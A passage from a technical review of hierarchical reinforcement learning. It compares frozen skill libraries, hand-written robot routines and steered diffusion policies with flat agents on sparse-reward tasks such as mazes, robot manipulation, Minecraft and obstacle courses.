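### Correct skills that slow learning

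Exploration can also suffer when the agent keeps all its basic actions. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) tested this in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, using a four-room grid with 104 cells. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The agent started each episode at a random place in the upper left room and received a reward of 1 for reaching a target near the lower right corner. It used Q-learning and chose at random 10% of the time. Besides the four basic actions, the agent had four skills, each of which took it to one of the doorways from anywhere in the grid by the best route. All results are averages over 50 runs.

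The agent that had these skills from the beginning learned more slowly than the agent without any. Until an agent finds the target, all its values are zero, so it chooses at random. Whenever the agent with skills chooses one, it ends up in a doorway, at least five steps from the target. As with the zigzag on the open grid, having eight choices instead of four also makes any particular sequence of basic actions less likely, here by a factor of 32 for five steps.

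Agents with skills learned faster than the agent without them when the skills were either switched off in the room with the target or withheld for the first 20 episodes. But switching skills off in the right room requires knowing where the target is, and an agent that has to wait for its skills gets no help in finding the first reward, which is when it needs help most. Jong and colleagues call the delay "somewhat brittle" in the slides of their talk.

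Another experiment casts doubt on some earlier successes with learned skills. Researchers often had their agents learn new skills partway through training by replaying stored experience, and found that learning then sped up. Jong and his co-authors reproduced the speedup, then gave another agent the same amount of replay without creating any skills. That agent improved just as much.

Optimism, which starts every untried choice with a high value, removed both the harm and the benefit of skills. Agents with and without skills learned at the same speed, even when a skill led straight to the target, because the agent still had to try every basic action in every cell to rule out a better option.

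The result changed when Jong and his co-authors removed the basic actions outside the target's room. One agent could use only the doorway skills there and only basic actions inside the room, and it learned very quickly. Its skills always ended in one of four doorways and its basic actions in one of 24 cells, so it never explored most of the grid. A second agent could also use the skills inside the target's room, and the old problem returned. Jong and his co-authors point out that a hard restriction lets an agent be optimistic without losing the benefit of its skills. This probably explains why Fruit and Lazaric's optimistic algorithm benefits from skills, since their skills replace the basic actions. To set such a restriction, the designer has to know where the basic actions will be needed.

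### Problems with solutions that repeat

In the four rooms, skills failed because they led to the wrong places. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) ask which problems have useful skills. They study problems with a single goal, no randomness in the moves and no reward before the goal, and they always add the skills to the basic actions.

They measure two kinds of difficulty. The difficulty of learning from experience is the number of choices multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution:

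$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A| \times E[d(s)]$$

Here $A$ contains the skills as well as the basic actions, and $d(s)$ is the number of choices in the shortest solution from state $s$. The difficulty of exploration is the average of $-\log q(s)$, where $q(s)$ is the probability that random choices lead from $s$ to the goal. In tests with four learning algorithms and many different sets of fixed action sequences, a combination of the two predicted fairly well how many steps an agent needed, with most correlations around 0.7 or higher.

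In the cliff-walking grid, a standard test problem, the agent always starts in the same corner, and the shortest safe route to the goal takes 13 moves: one up, eleven to the right and one down. With four basic actions, $J_{\text{learn}}$ is $4 \times 13 = 52$. Adding a skill that runs the entire route reduces it to $5 \times 1 = 5$. An agent choosing at random follows this route about once in 67 million attempts with only the basic actions, and once in five with the skill.

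A small Rubik's cube is very different, because nearly every starting position needs its own solution. The agent has three basic actions, which are quarter turns of three faces. Adding a half turn of each face doubles the number of actions, so it reduces $J_{\text{learn}}$ only if it cuts the average solution to less than half its length. But a half turn shortens a solution by only one step, and only where the solution turns the same face twice in a row. LEMMA, an algorithm that selects action sequences from example solutions, selected none for the cube.

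Li and his co-authors capture this difference with a measure they call incompressibility. Roughly, it compares the information needed to specify a starting state with the information needed to write out its solution in basic actions. It is 0 for the cliff, which has a single starting state. They prove that the higher the incompressibility, the less skills can reduce either kind of difficulty. They also measured how many steps an agent needed with skills from a skill-learning algorithm, as a fraction of the steps it needed without them:

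| Problem | Incompressibility | Steps with skills ÷ steps without |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff-walking grid | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Grid with two objects to pick up in order | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

These numbers overstate how much the skills help, because Li and his co-authors recorded a ratio of 1 whenever the skills didn't help. Each number is an average of five runs. The difference between the two puzzles is well within the margin of error, but the gap between the grids and the puzzles is far too large to be noise.

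Their theory also explains why, for some problems, adding skills that are fixed action sequences makes exploration harder no matter which sequences the designer picks. This happens when solutions are spread almost evenly over all possible action sequences, so favouring some sequences only makes the rest harder to find. Skills that react to the state have an advantage because one skill can solve many different states. Li and his co-authors conclude that skills generally help exploration more than they help learning from experience the agent already has.

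These libraries all include the basic actions, so the limits they impose are soft. If a hard limit leaves some state without a solution, $q(s)$ is zero for that state and the exploration difficulty is infinite.

### How many samples skills save

Another line of theory counts the samples an agent needs before its policy is within some error $\epsilon$ of the best. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for a two-level agent that learns to reach many different goals:

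$$N \propto \frac{|S|\,|G|\,|\Omega|}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\epsilon^2} + \frac{|S|\,|\Omega|\,|A|\,n^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

$S$, $G$, $\Omega$ and $A$ are the sets of states, goals, skills and basic actions, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $n$ is now the average number of time steps per skill. The left-hand fraction measures the difficulty of learning to choose skills, and the right-hand one measures the difficulty of learning the skills themselves. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of analysis and credits it to Robert and colleagues (2023).

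If the library is frozen, the skills are already trained and the agent only has to learn how to choose among them. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and skills that last ten steps, $(1-\gamma^n)^3$ is about 870 times larger than $(1-\gamma)^3$. An agent with as many skills as basic actions would therefore need about 870 times fewer samples than a flat agent. Each sample covers ten time steps, so the agent would need about 87 times fewer time steps. This saving disappears if the library has 87 times as many skills as basic actions. If skills last only one step and the agent has to learn them too, the two-level agent needs more samples than a flat one.

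Skills can also save samples when the same situation occurs in many places. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, consider problems such as a building in which movement works the same way in every room. Their agent is given this information in advance, so it can apply what it learns in one room to all the others. With sparse rewards, the upper bound on the number of episodes it needs is lower than the flat agent's by a factor equal to the number of rooms.

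That result doesn't carry over directly to frozen skills, because in that setting the agent learns its skills and its high-level policy together. The result also requires that a skill close to the best at its own task end in nearly the same states as the best one. Dietterich's two-door robot doesn't meet this condition, because its two exits can be equally good for leaving the room. As with Parr and Russell's machines, the guarantee covers only the policies the hierarchy allows.

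Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, are the first to prove how quickly an agent's estimates settle in Q-learning with options when the aim is to maximise average reward. The expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates. Their bound is lower when the agent updates its estimates after every basic action instead of waiting for the option to end, because one term in the bound then no longer grows with the number of options. These rates are for learning the best use of a given set of options, so they don't indicate whether a flat agent would learn faster.

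Much of the theory also assumes that the skills are good. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) object in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that earlier guarantees rely on nearly optimal options, which designers usually don't have. In their tests with neural networks, most of the benefit of a hierarchy came from better exploration.

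## Experiments with frozen skills under sparse rewards

In theory, a frozen library can make the first reward much easier or much harder to find, depending on where its skills take the agent. Researchers have tested this on simulated bodies since about 2016 and on real robots more recently. The oldest results are mostly of historical interest because flat agents have improved so much since then.

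### Simulated bodies

In *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016), Heess, Wayne and colleagues split a simulated body's controller into two networks. The "spinal" network received only information about the body itself and learned to move by practising simple tasks. The researchers then froze it and added a "cortical" network, which received all the sensor readings and made decisions less often. The cortical network could move the joints only by changing the spinal network's inputs, so each of its outputs selected a latent skill.

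The bodies ranged from a swimming snake to a humanoid. The two-part controller learned tasks, some with sparse rewards, on which a single network that had to learn everything at once failed completely. Florensa and colleagues, who independently developed a similar method, point out that Heess and colleagues had to specify a set of goals for the first stage of training. Florensa's swimmer needed only a reward for speed.

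The experiments tested the swimmer's frozen skills in four mazes and in a task called Gather. Two of the mazes were mirror-image U-shaped corridors, and the other two shared a layout but had the goal in opposite corners. In the mazes, the swimmer received a reward of 1 when it reached the goal and nothing before that. In Gather, it received 1 for each green ball it collected and −1 for each red one.

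Standard algorithms could not solve these tasks from the sparse reward alone, so Florensa and his co-authors also gave the flat agent the speed reward they had used to train the skills. It still did poorly in every maze, while the agents with skills learned much faster, partly because they had far fewer decisions to make.

Each learning curve averages ten runs, two for each of five separately trained libraries. Florensa and his co-authors did not pick the best library first, which they say most earlier work had done. Some libraries lacked a movement that a maze required, and the agents that used them scored zero. The average therefore mixes agents that solved the maze with agents that may have had no way to solve it. A swimmer without a turning skill could sometimes still turn a corner by pushing forwards against the wall until its body swung round. More varied libraries helped in Gather,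 where the swimmer had to steer towards some balls and away from others, but they did not always help in the mazes. The method also had trouble with a less stable four-legged body when the manager switched skills.

In *Hierarchical Visuomotor Control of Humanoids*, Merel, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) combined frozen motor skills with vision. They first trained low-level policies, which received only information about the body, to imitate motion-capture recordings. A high-level policy then received images from a camera that moved with the humanoid and switched among the frozen low-level policies. In one task, the humanoid searched a maze for balls and was rewarded only for reaching them. A flat agent that starts with random torques falls over almost at once, so it has little chance of ever touching a ball.

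In all three studies, the agents with skills had also been trained beforehand, so their success doesn't show that the whole process takes less training.

### Hand-written routines for a robot arm

A programmer can avoid the first stage of training by writing the skills by hand. Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov (2021) did this in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives*. Their method, RAPS, uses a small library of routines they wrote for a simulated robot arm, such as lifting, pushing and grasping from above. Each routine takes a few settings, calculates a target position and moves the arm towards it for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 300. Lifting has one setting, the height. Grasping from above has four: two for the position, one for how far to go down and one for how far to close the gripper.

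The routines use only the robot's state, so they contain no information about where the objects are. The high-level policy has to infer the objects' positions from camera images and choose both a routine and its settings. With ten routines that have three settings each, the policy outputs 40 numbers, ten to choose the routine and thirty for the settings of all ten routines. The program uses only the settings of the chosen routine.

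Every task gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Dalal and colleagues trained each agent for three days on Metaworld, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks. They report that the agent with routines solved 43 tasks and the flat agent solved 21. Elsewhere they say the agent learned "to solve or make progress on" the 43 tasks, so the number may include partial successes.

They also compared three learning algorithms on six tasks in a simulated kitchen. PPO learns only from recent experience, SAC also reuses old experience, and Dreamer learns a model of the environment and practises inside it. Averaging the published success rates over the six tasks gives the following:

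| Algorithm | Basic actions | Routines |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| SAC | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Dreamer | 0.71 | 0.96 |

With the routines, the choice of algorithm hardly matters, but their benefit depends heavily on the flat agent used for comparison. With Dreamer, about two-thirds of the remaining gap comes from a single task, opening a hinged cabinet, which flat agents never managed and agents with routines always did. With SAC, the flat agent did better at the light switch, with a success rate of 0.86 compared with 0.67 for the agent with routines. Each rate comes from only 15 trials, so that difference may be chance.

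Dalal and colleagues also helped the flat agents by letting them command the gripper's position, because these agents did badly when they had to set the speed of each joint. This makes the flat agent a stronger baseline than one that outputs torques, and the results for the routines more convincing.

Dalal and colleagues measured training time in hours and in network updates, because counting basic steps would ignore how long each decision takes to compute. When they counted basic steps on four of the kitchen tasks, the agents' results were closer, but the agent with routines still did best. On a real arm, this agent completed each attempt 32 times faster than the flat agent because it stopped to process an image much less often.

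A library of routines cannot produce every movement, so Dalal and colleagues added a routine that moves the gripper by any chosen amount. This still gives the agent less control than its basic actions would. The target stays fixed throughout the routine, so the agent can trace a circle only as a long series of separate moves. The agent also cannot stop a routine early, so it cannot react quickly to a moving object.

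Another test had four subtasks in a row. The agent with routines quickly solved three of them. SPIRL, which learns its skills from recorded demonstrations, improved quickly at first but stopped after one or two. The flat agent learned slowly but eventually solved almost three. Its overtaking SPIRL resembles the point in regret theory at which the flat agent catches up, but the two agents also had different action spaces: SPIRL's skills controlled joint speeds, while the flat agent controlled the gripper. PARROT, whose invertible network allows every action in principle, also got no further than two subtasks. Both SPIRL and PARROT struggled with subtasks that did not appear in the demonstrations.

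### What causes the gain

With skills, an agent's decisions last longer and are more meaningful, such as "go to that corner" instead of "apply this torque". Either change could make it easier to explore or to learn from experience already collected. Nachum and colleagues tried to separate these four possible benefits.

The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside to reach a target, or push a block to a target, with or without a maze. The main hierarchical agent, HIRO, has a high-level policy that picks a position near the robot every ten steps and a low-level policy that receives its own reward for getting close to that position. Both policies learn at the same time. HIRO did well on the tasks within ten million steps, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress.

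The first experiment varied how long each high-level decision lasted. The same number usually sets both how long the agent keeps a goal while exploring and how many steps each training example covers, but Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. For training, using examples that covered more than one step was important in two of the tasks, and lengthening them further had no consistent effect. For exploration, longer decisions tended to help in three of the tasks. But even an agent that picked a new goal at every step made progress that the flat agents did not, so the length of the decisions could not be the main explanation for the difference.

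Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each batch of its training data was 70% from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent still had to learn which torques to apply, but it no longer had to discover the rewarding parts of the environment by itself. If meaningful actions made learning easier, HIRO should still have clearly outperformed it.

The shadow agent, a flat agent trained on HIRO's experience, performed about as well as HIRO in three of the tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. To do this, it had to add up the rewards of several consecutive steps, ideally three, before relying on its own estimate of what would follow. This gave it most of what HIRO gained from long training examples. A flat agent with the same multi-step rewards but without HIRO's experience still got almost nowhere.

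The remaining explanation was exploration, which Nachum and colleagues tested with two simpler agents. Explore & Exploit trains two flat policies, one to earn the task's reward and one to reach randomly chosen positions. At regular intervals, the program picks which policy controls the robot, choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Neither policy instructs the other, and both learn from all the data. Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task's reward and picks one at random at each interval.

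Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble both came close to HIRO on most of the tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble when the robot had to push a block aside. Keeping one policy in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Neither agent has a high-level policy that learns what to do next, so most of the gain on these tasks doesn't require one.

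A decade earlier, Jong and colleagues had similarly found on small grids that replaying old experience accounted for some of the supposed benefit of skills. In the newer study, separate networks did help. HIRO and both of its imitators did worse when their policies shared a single network than when each policy had its own.

### From learned skills to frozen ones

These findings apply only partly to frozen skills, because HIRO's low-level policy was still learning to walk during the ten million steps. It could adapt to whatever goals the high-level policy set, so it imposed no permanent limit. HIRO also explored poorly at first, as a flat agent does, because a robot that cannot yet walk does not get far whichever position it aims for.

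With a frozen library, the robot can walk from the start of the new task, so exploration may benefit more than Nachum and colleagues measured. Agents trained with Explore & Exploit or Switching Ensemble would have to learn to walk before they could match it. However, the high-level policy cannot correct any weakness in the way the robot walks.

Frozen skills may also make learning easier in a way that jointly learned skills do not. In the study of hand-written routines by Dalal and colleagues, the flat agents failed at two Metaworld tasks, putting an object together and taking it apart. They failed even with a dense reward, which rises as the agent gets closer to success. A dense reward removes much of the exploration problem, so the flat agents probably also had difficulty controlling the arm precisely enough, which the routines handle for agents that use them.

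Dalal and colleagues also found direct evidence that the routines improve exploration. They let agents explore the kitchen without any reward and learn a model of it before giving them a task. The agent that had explored with routines learned to open the hinged cabinet after one more hour of training, faster than the agent that had explored with basic actions.

Nachum and colleagues did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks, and they acknowledge that sparser rewards might call for other ways of exploring. A more direct test of frozen skills would train a shadow agent, which does not use the skills, on the experience of an agent that does. If the shadow agent did equally well, designers could use the library only to collect data and avoid its permanent limits.

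### Steering a frozen robot policy through its noise

Many robots now use a single large policy trained on human demonstrations instead of a list of separate skills. A common type, the diffusion policy, starts with a vector of random numbers and turns it into a robot action by removing noise over several steps. Flow-matching policies work similarly. If the process adds no further randomness, the starting noise $w$ and the current state $s$ fully determine the action, $a = F(s, w)$.

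The noise normally comes from a standard normal distribution. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with the output of a small policy that learns from reward, and left the large policy unchanged. They call the method DSRL. The small policy can treat the frozen network as part of the environment, with next-state probabilities and rewards

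$$P^{W}(\cdot \mid s, w) = P(\cdot \mid s, F(s,w)), \qquad r^{W}(s,w) = r(s, F(s,w))$$

where $P$ and $r$ belong to the original task. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can then choose $w$ as if it were an ordinary action. The small policy is a high-level policy, the frozen network is the low-level policy, and the noise is the code that selects a latent skill.

The skills can be short. π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, outputs actions in blocks of 50. Each action has 32 numbers, so one choice of noise determines 1,600 numbers. A long behaviour consists of many blocks, and the frozen network receives a new camera image before each one.

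Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on real robot arms with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise:

| Task | Frozen policy alone | After steering | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 episodes |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 episodes |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 episodes |

The first two improvements are too large to be luck, but the third could be, since it amounts to four more successes in 20 attempts.

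The cube task also has the fairest comparison with a flat agent. The frozen policy had learned from ten human demonstrations, and the flat agent, which used the RLPD algorithm, received the same ten. The flat agent failed all ten of its test attempts, even when a person corrected it during training. Pre-training on a huge dataset can't explain this difference. But 40 episodes is very little practice for a flat agent, and the test used only one algorithm.

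Other tests started from a policy trained on more than 60,000 recorded robot trajectories. On three tasks, 100 to 150 episodes of steering improved the policy substantially, and RLPD again learned nothing.

Freezing the large policy lets the agent do some of its exploration without moving the robot. Many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action, especially where the human demonstrators all did the same thing, and the agent can find out which ones by running the network on a computer. One version of DSRL applies what it learns about an action to every noise vector that produces it, and it needed about half as many samples on a simulated task. If the network were still changing, the agent would have to keep redoing these calculations.

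### What steering can't reach

Wagenmaker and colleagues note that diffusion policies, unlike PARROT's invertible network, don't guarantee that every action has a noise input that produces it, so some actions may be out of reach. The usual implementation of DSRL also restricts the noise to a fixed range. As with the clipped codes in the one-dimensional example, this can make actions that were only unlikely impossible.

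Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that steering works as long as the frozen policy shows some behaviour that helps with the task. They tested it on policies trained on demonstrations from skilled, adequate and inexperienced operators. Only the policies trained on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations slowed it down, and only at first.

Their tests on stored data are less uniform. There the agent cannot explore, so the results depend mainly on what the frozen policy can do and how well the agent learns to use it. In the four tasks below, the frozen policy alone never succeeded. The table gives success rates in per cent for DSRL and for the best of the other methods:

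| Simulated task | DSRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in one scene | 88 | 76 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 37 | 26 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 0 | 16 |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 0 | 27 |

A success rate of zero before steering therefore doesn't predict whether steering will work, because a policy may have all the movements a task needs but never put them in the right order. In the last two tasks, either the frozen policy lacked a movement or the agent failed to find it, and the averages don't show which.

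Larger policies can also fail when their input noise has an unusual length. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in world-action models, which predict the robot's actions together with a short video of what will happen. One of these models starts from 506,880 random numbers for the video alone. A vector of $N$ standard normal numbers has a length close to $\sqrt{N}$, and at this size the length varies by only about 0.1%, so the model has hardly ever received noise of any other length. It failed when the researchers made the noise more than 5% longer or shorter. DSRL's noise was 0.003 times the usual length and never led to a success.

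Their solution is to let the small policy choose only $r$ numbers. A fixed random matrix turns these into a direction $d$ of length 1 in the full noise space, and the program mixes it with fresh noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z = \sqrt{1 - s^2}\,\varepsilon + s\sqrt{N}\,d$$

The (0 to 1) parameter $s$ sets the strength of the steering. The two parts contribute $(1-s^2)N$ and $s^2N$ to the expected squared length, so the total is always $N$, whatever the small policy outputs. The fresh noise also provides some exploration around the chosen direction.

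The agent can now reach only a thin slice of the noise space, but Liu and colleagues prove that this slice often still contains noise that improves on the frozen policy. If a share $p$ of all noise vectors would improve on the policy in some state, a random slice misses all of them with probability at most $(1-p)^r$. With $r = 32$, this bound is about 3% for $p = 0.1$ and about 72% for $p = 0.01$. If no noise leads to a better action, $p = 0$ and the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes full-strength steering and noise of exactly the usual length, which the real system only approximates.

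Across ten combinations of model and task, steering the video noise in this way raised the average success rate by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for DSRL applied to the action noise. Small policies trained in simulation also worked on a real two-armed robot without further training.

Other recent methods also keep the large policy frozen but steer it differently. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) adds a learned correction to ordinary random noise, so the network's input stays closer to what it received in training. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses a second network, which estimates the value of actions, to push the action towards better ones while the frozen network generates it from unaltered noise. This raised the success rate on six real-robot tasks from 60.0% to 82.5%. Because the push comes partway through, the robot may end up with an action that the frozen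 network would be very unlikely to produce alone.

Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, argue that a policy that starts out weak should not be frozen. They say that steering learns quickly if the original policy already covers the best actions, but has difficulty exploring new behaviour. Their method retrains the whole policy, and they report that it clearly outperforms steering and can bring poor policies to nearly full success. Three of them also worked on the steering method DSRL.

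### Flat agents that find the reward anyway

Agents can also deal with sparse rewards without frozen skills. Hafner, Pasukonis, Ba and Lillicrap (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3, a successor to the Dreamer algorithm used in the kitchen experiments. Like its predecessor, it learns a model that predicts the results of its actions and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of steps, including cutting wood, making progressively better tools and digging deep underground.

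DreamerV3 has no skill library and chooses a basic action at every time step, so long tasks with sparse rewards don't always require skills. The older experiments in which every flat agent failed are therefore weak evidence that such tasks require them.

But the Minecraft task was easier to explore than a maze with a single reward at the end. The agent received a reward at each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and an agent that acts at random can find a log. Some of its basic actions also worked like skills. Crafting a tool took one action, while a human player has to arrange items in a menu. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that still acts partly at random rarely holds down the same button long enough to break one. A skill that kept the button pressed would have solved this problem too.

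DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps per second. A simulator can shorten this by running many copies of the game at once, but a single robot arm cannot practice in parallel. The steered π0 policy learned to turn on the toaster in about 11,000 steps, not counting its pre-training.

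## General skills and specific skills

A skill library that helps a robot cross a maze may be useless when the robot has to kick a ball. Suppose a walking skill takes one number, the distance to cover, and its low-level policy places the feet. Almost any number the agent picks will move the robot, so even random choices take it to new places. But the agent can't aim a kick, because it has no control over the feet. A skill that also takes foot positions makes the kick possible, but the agent then has more numbers to get right, and many combinations leave the robot standing in place.

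In *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, Gehring and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between specific skills, which leave the agent few choices, and general skills, which leave it many. They argue that earlier work mostly favoured specific skills, often implicitly, because it was usually tested on mazes, where most of the task is moving the body from place to place.

One of their examples is HIRO, the hierarchical agent from the corridor and block-pushing experiments. Its goals can include joint angles as well as the robot's position, but position has a much larger range and so dominates the low-level policy's reward. When Gehring and colleagues rescaled the reward so that every part of the goal counted equally, HIRO reached only the nearest of three test targets in a maze. Its success there had depended on a built-in preference for changing position.

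### One robot, 31 skills

To measure the trade-off, Gehring and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and is controlled through six joint torques. They chose five features for skills to control: the torso's forward position, height and lean, and the position of each foot. Each skill controls a different combination of these features, which gives $2^5 - 1 = 31$ skills. The high-level policy sets target values for the features the skill controls. Each foot position has two coordinates, so the most general skill takes seven numbers and the most specific ones take one.

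A single network learned all 31 skills in an empty environment. The training program repeatedly picked a random combination of features and random targets for them, and rewarded the robot for getting closer to those targets. The researchers then froze the network. In the later tasks it always output its average action, so random noise added no movements beyond those in the library.

General skills were also less reliable. The more features a skill controlled, the less often the robot reached its targets, partly because some were impossible to reach. The program drew targets from a box, but each foot can only reach an area shaped roughly like a half moon.

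Six of the seven test tasks had sparse rewards. In Hurdles, Limbo and a mixture of the two, the robot received a reward of 1 for each obstacle it passed. Stairs gave 1 for each step of a staircase that went up and then down, and Gaps gave 1 for each new platform the robot reached. In GoalWall, the robot received a single reward of 1 for kicking a ball into a target area on a wall. A fall ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The seventh task, PoleBalance, gave 1 at every time step until a pole on top of the robot tipped over, for up to 1,000 steps.

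Gehring and colleagues first gave each agent one of the 31 skills and trained a separate high-level policy for every skill and task. No skill was best on all seven tasks. The skill that controlled only the three torso features did well on most tasks but badly on Gaps and GoalWall. Control over the feet was essential for GoalWall, and even with it only a few runs came close to a perfect score. The most general skill made progress on every task, but more specific skills generally did better.

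### Choosing among the skills

A designer who doesn't know the task in advance can't know which skill to provide. Gehring and colleagues' method, HSD-3, leaves this decision to the agent. Every five steps, one policy picks the features to control and a second policy picks their target values. The frozen network then moves the joints. On the stairs, the agent mostly controlled its torso on the way up, and both its torso and right foot on the way down.

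The table gives the average score after 7.5 million steps, with the standard deviation over nine runs. The flat agent used SAC, the algorithm that reuses old experience. The researchers found the best single skill for each task by trying all 31, so that column shows what a designer could have achieved by knowing the best choice in advance.

| Task | Flat agent | Most general skill | Best single skill | HSD-3 |
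|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 2.2 ± 6.2 | 15.0 ± 1.4 | 15.0 ± 1.0 | 15.3 ± 2.0 |
| Limbo | −0.1 ± 0.2 | 11.0 ± 1.0 | 12.2 ± 1.0 | 11.7 ± 0.9 |
| Hurdles and Limbo | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 10.8 ± 1.4 | 12.7 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 1.3 |
| Stairs | 5.0 ± 4.8 | 15.2 ± 0.9 | 16.2 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 0.7 |
| Gaps | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 14.5 ± 9.3 | 14.0 ± 11.3 | 15.1 ± 8.9 |
| GoalWall | −0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
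| PoleBalance | 866.8 ± 104.5 | 789.5 ± 79.1 | 868.2 ± 91.1 | 876.0 ± 36.9 |

Many of these averages combine runs that found the reward with runs that never did. On Hurdles, only two of the flat agent's nine runs scored above zero. On GoalWall, five runs with the most general skill and four with the best single skill scored zero, so HSD-3's average of 0.9 is mainly due to fewer failed runs. On Gaps, two of nine runs failed for each of the three methods with skills, and the small differences between those methods mean little. The nine runs with skills also used only three separately trained networks, so they are not fully independent.

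Gehring and colleagues note that flat agents do well on the five obstacle courses if they also receive a simple reward for moving forward, so the flat agent's low scores don't show that it was unable to run or jump. The skills made up for the lack of that reward because the researchers had included forward movement among the five features.

HSD-3 clearly outperformed the most general skill on Stairs and GoalWall but had no advantage on Hurdles. On the two tasks with limbo bars, the best single skill had a slightly higher average than HSD-3, so the main benefit of HSD-3 was that nobody had to test 31 skills first. Learning which skill to choose can be hard. A simpler version picked a skill for each task with a bandit algorithm, which favours whichever option has given the best rewards so far. It scored 2.6 on Hurdles and failed on most of the other tasks.

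Performance depended on how a skill was trained as well as how many settings it had. When the researchers trained a network on the most general skill alone, without the other 30, scores fell on most tasks and the agent made no progress on GoalWall, even though the high-level policy still had the same seven numbers to choose.

### When reward is frequent

In PoleBalance the robot receives a reward from the first step, so better exploration helps little and acting through a skill brings only disadvantages. The agent with the most general skill scored 789.5, about 9% less than the flat agent.

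Longer decisions can't explain this loss, because PoleBalance demands quick reactions, so the researchers let the high-level policy choose again at every step. The agent also chose seven numbers to the flat agent's six, so having fewer settings can't explain the loss either. The remaining explanation is the frozen network between the agent's choices and the joints. The network either excluded some useful torques or made their effects harder to learn, but a score after a fixed amount of training can't distinguish a permanent limit from slow learning.

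The evidence for a loss is modest, since the difference of 77 points is a little under twice its standard error. The best single skill and HSD-3 both matched the flat agent, so a frozen network doesn't always lower the score. Whether the score fell on this task depended on the skill, and no skill brought a clear gain.

Newer experiments show the same contrast more sharply. *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) compares the flat agent DreamerV3 with Director, a hierarchical agent whose high-level policy sets goals for its low-level policy, and with MRS, the paper's own improved version of Director. DreamerV3 scored higher than MRS on five of six movement tasks with frequent rewards, sometimes by a small margin. When rewarded for making a simulated cheetah run fast, DreamerV3 scored 922, MRS 866 and Director 435. In two large mazes with a reward only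 at the goal, DreamerV3 scored 0 in every run, while MRS averaged 2,299 and 2,224.

Both hierarchical agents keep training their low-level policies, so freezing can't be why they lag behind on the movement tasks. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lag to the goals, which carry too little detail for precise control. *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space*, a 2026 paper on a jumping four-legged robot with a fixed set of skills, mentions a similar drawback. Its high-level policy controls the skills through velocity commands, which may give it less control over individual joints than a policy trained end to end.

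### Fewer choices, more states

Gehring and colleagues also compared how many different states the agents visited. Joint angles and positions vary continuously, so hardly any state occurs twice. The researchers therefore used SimHash, a method that turns each observation into a short code and usually gives similar observations the same code. They estimated the number of distinct states by counting the different codes.

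Agents with skills generally visited more states than the flat agent, but this did not always bring more reward. HIRO and an agent with skills from DIAYN, a method that rewards skills for being distinguishable, visited many states on four of the obstacle courses, but HIRO's average score on each was below 1. HSD-3 found fewer new states once its score had levelled off, as expected of an agent that has learned what to do and keeps doing it.

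A high count may not mean that the robot travelled far, because SimHash worked on the full observation, which includes every joint and the randomly placed obstacles. A robot that thrashes about near the start might produce many codes.

In *Subwords as Skills*, Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a library of skills for a simulated four-legged robot from recordings of movement in a maze. They grouped the recorded joint torques into 16 typical actions, then repeatedly joined the most common pair of neighbouring actions into a longer sequence. This procedure, byte-pair encoding, is a standard way to split text into pieces for language models. They kept 16 sequences of up to ten actions as the library and discarded the rest.

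Sixteen actions can form $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ten-step sequences. With the library, the robot could choose among only 16 sequences at a time. Yet in the first million steps it spread through much of a medium-sized maze, while a flat agent with the same 16 typical actions stayed close to the start. All five runs with the library went on to solve that maze.

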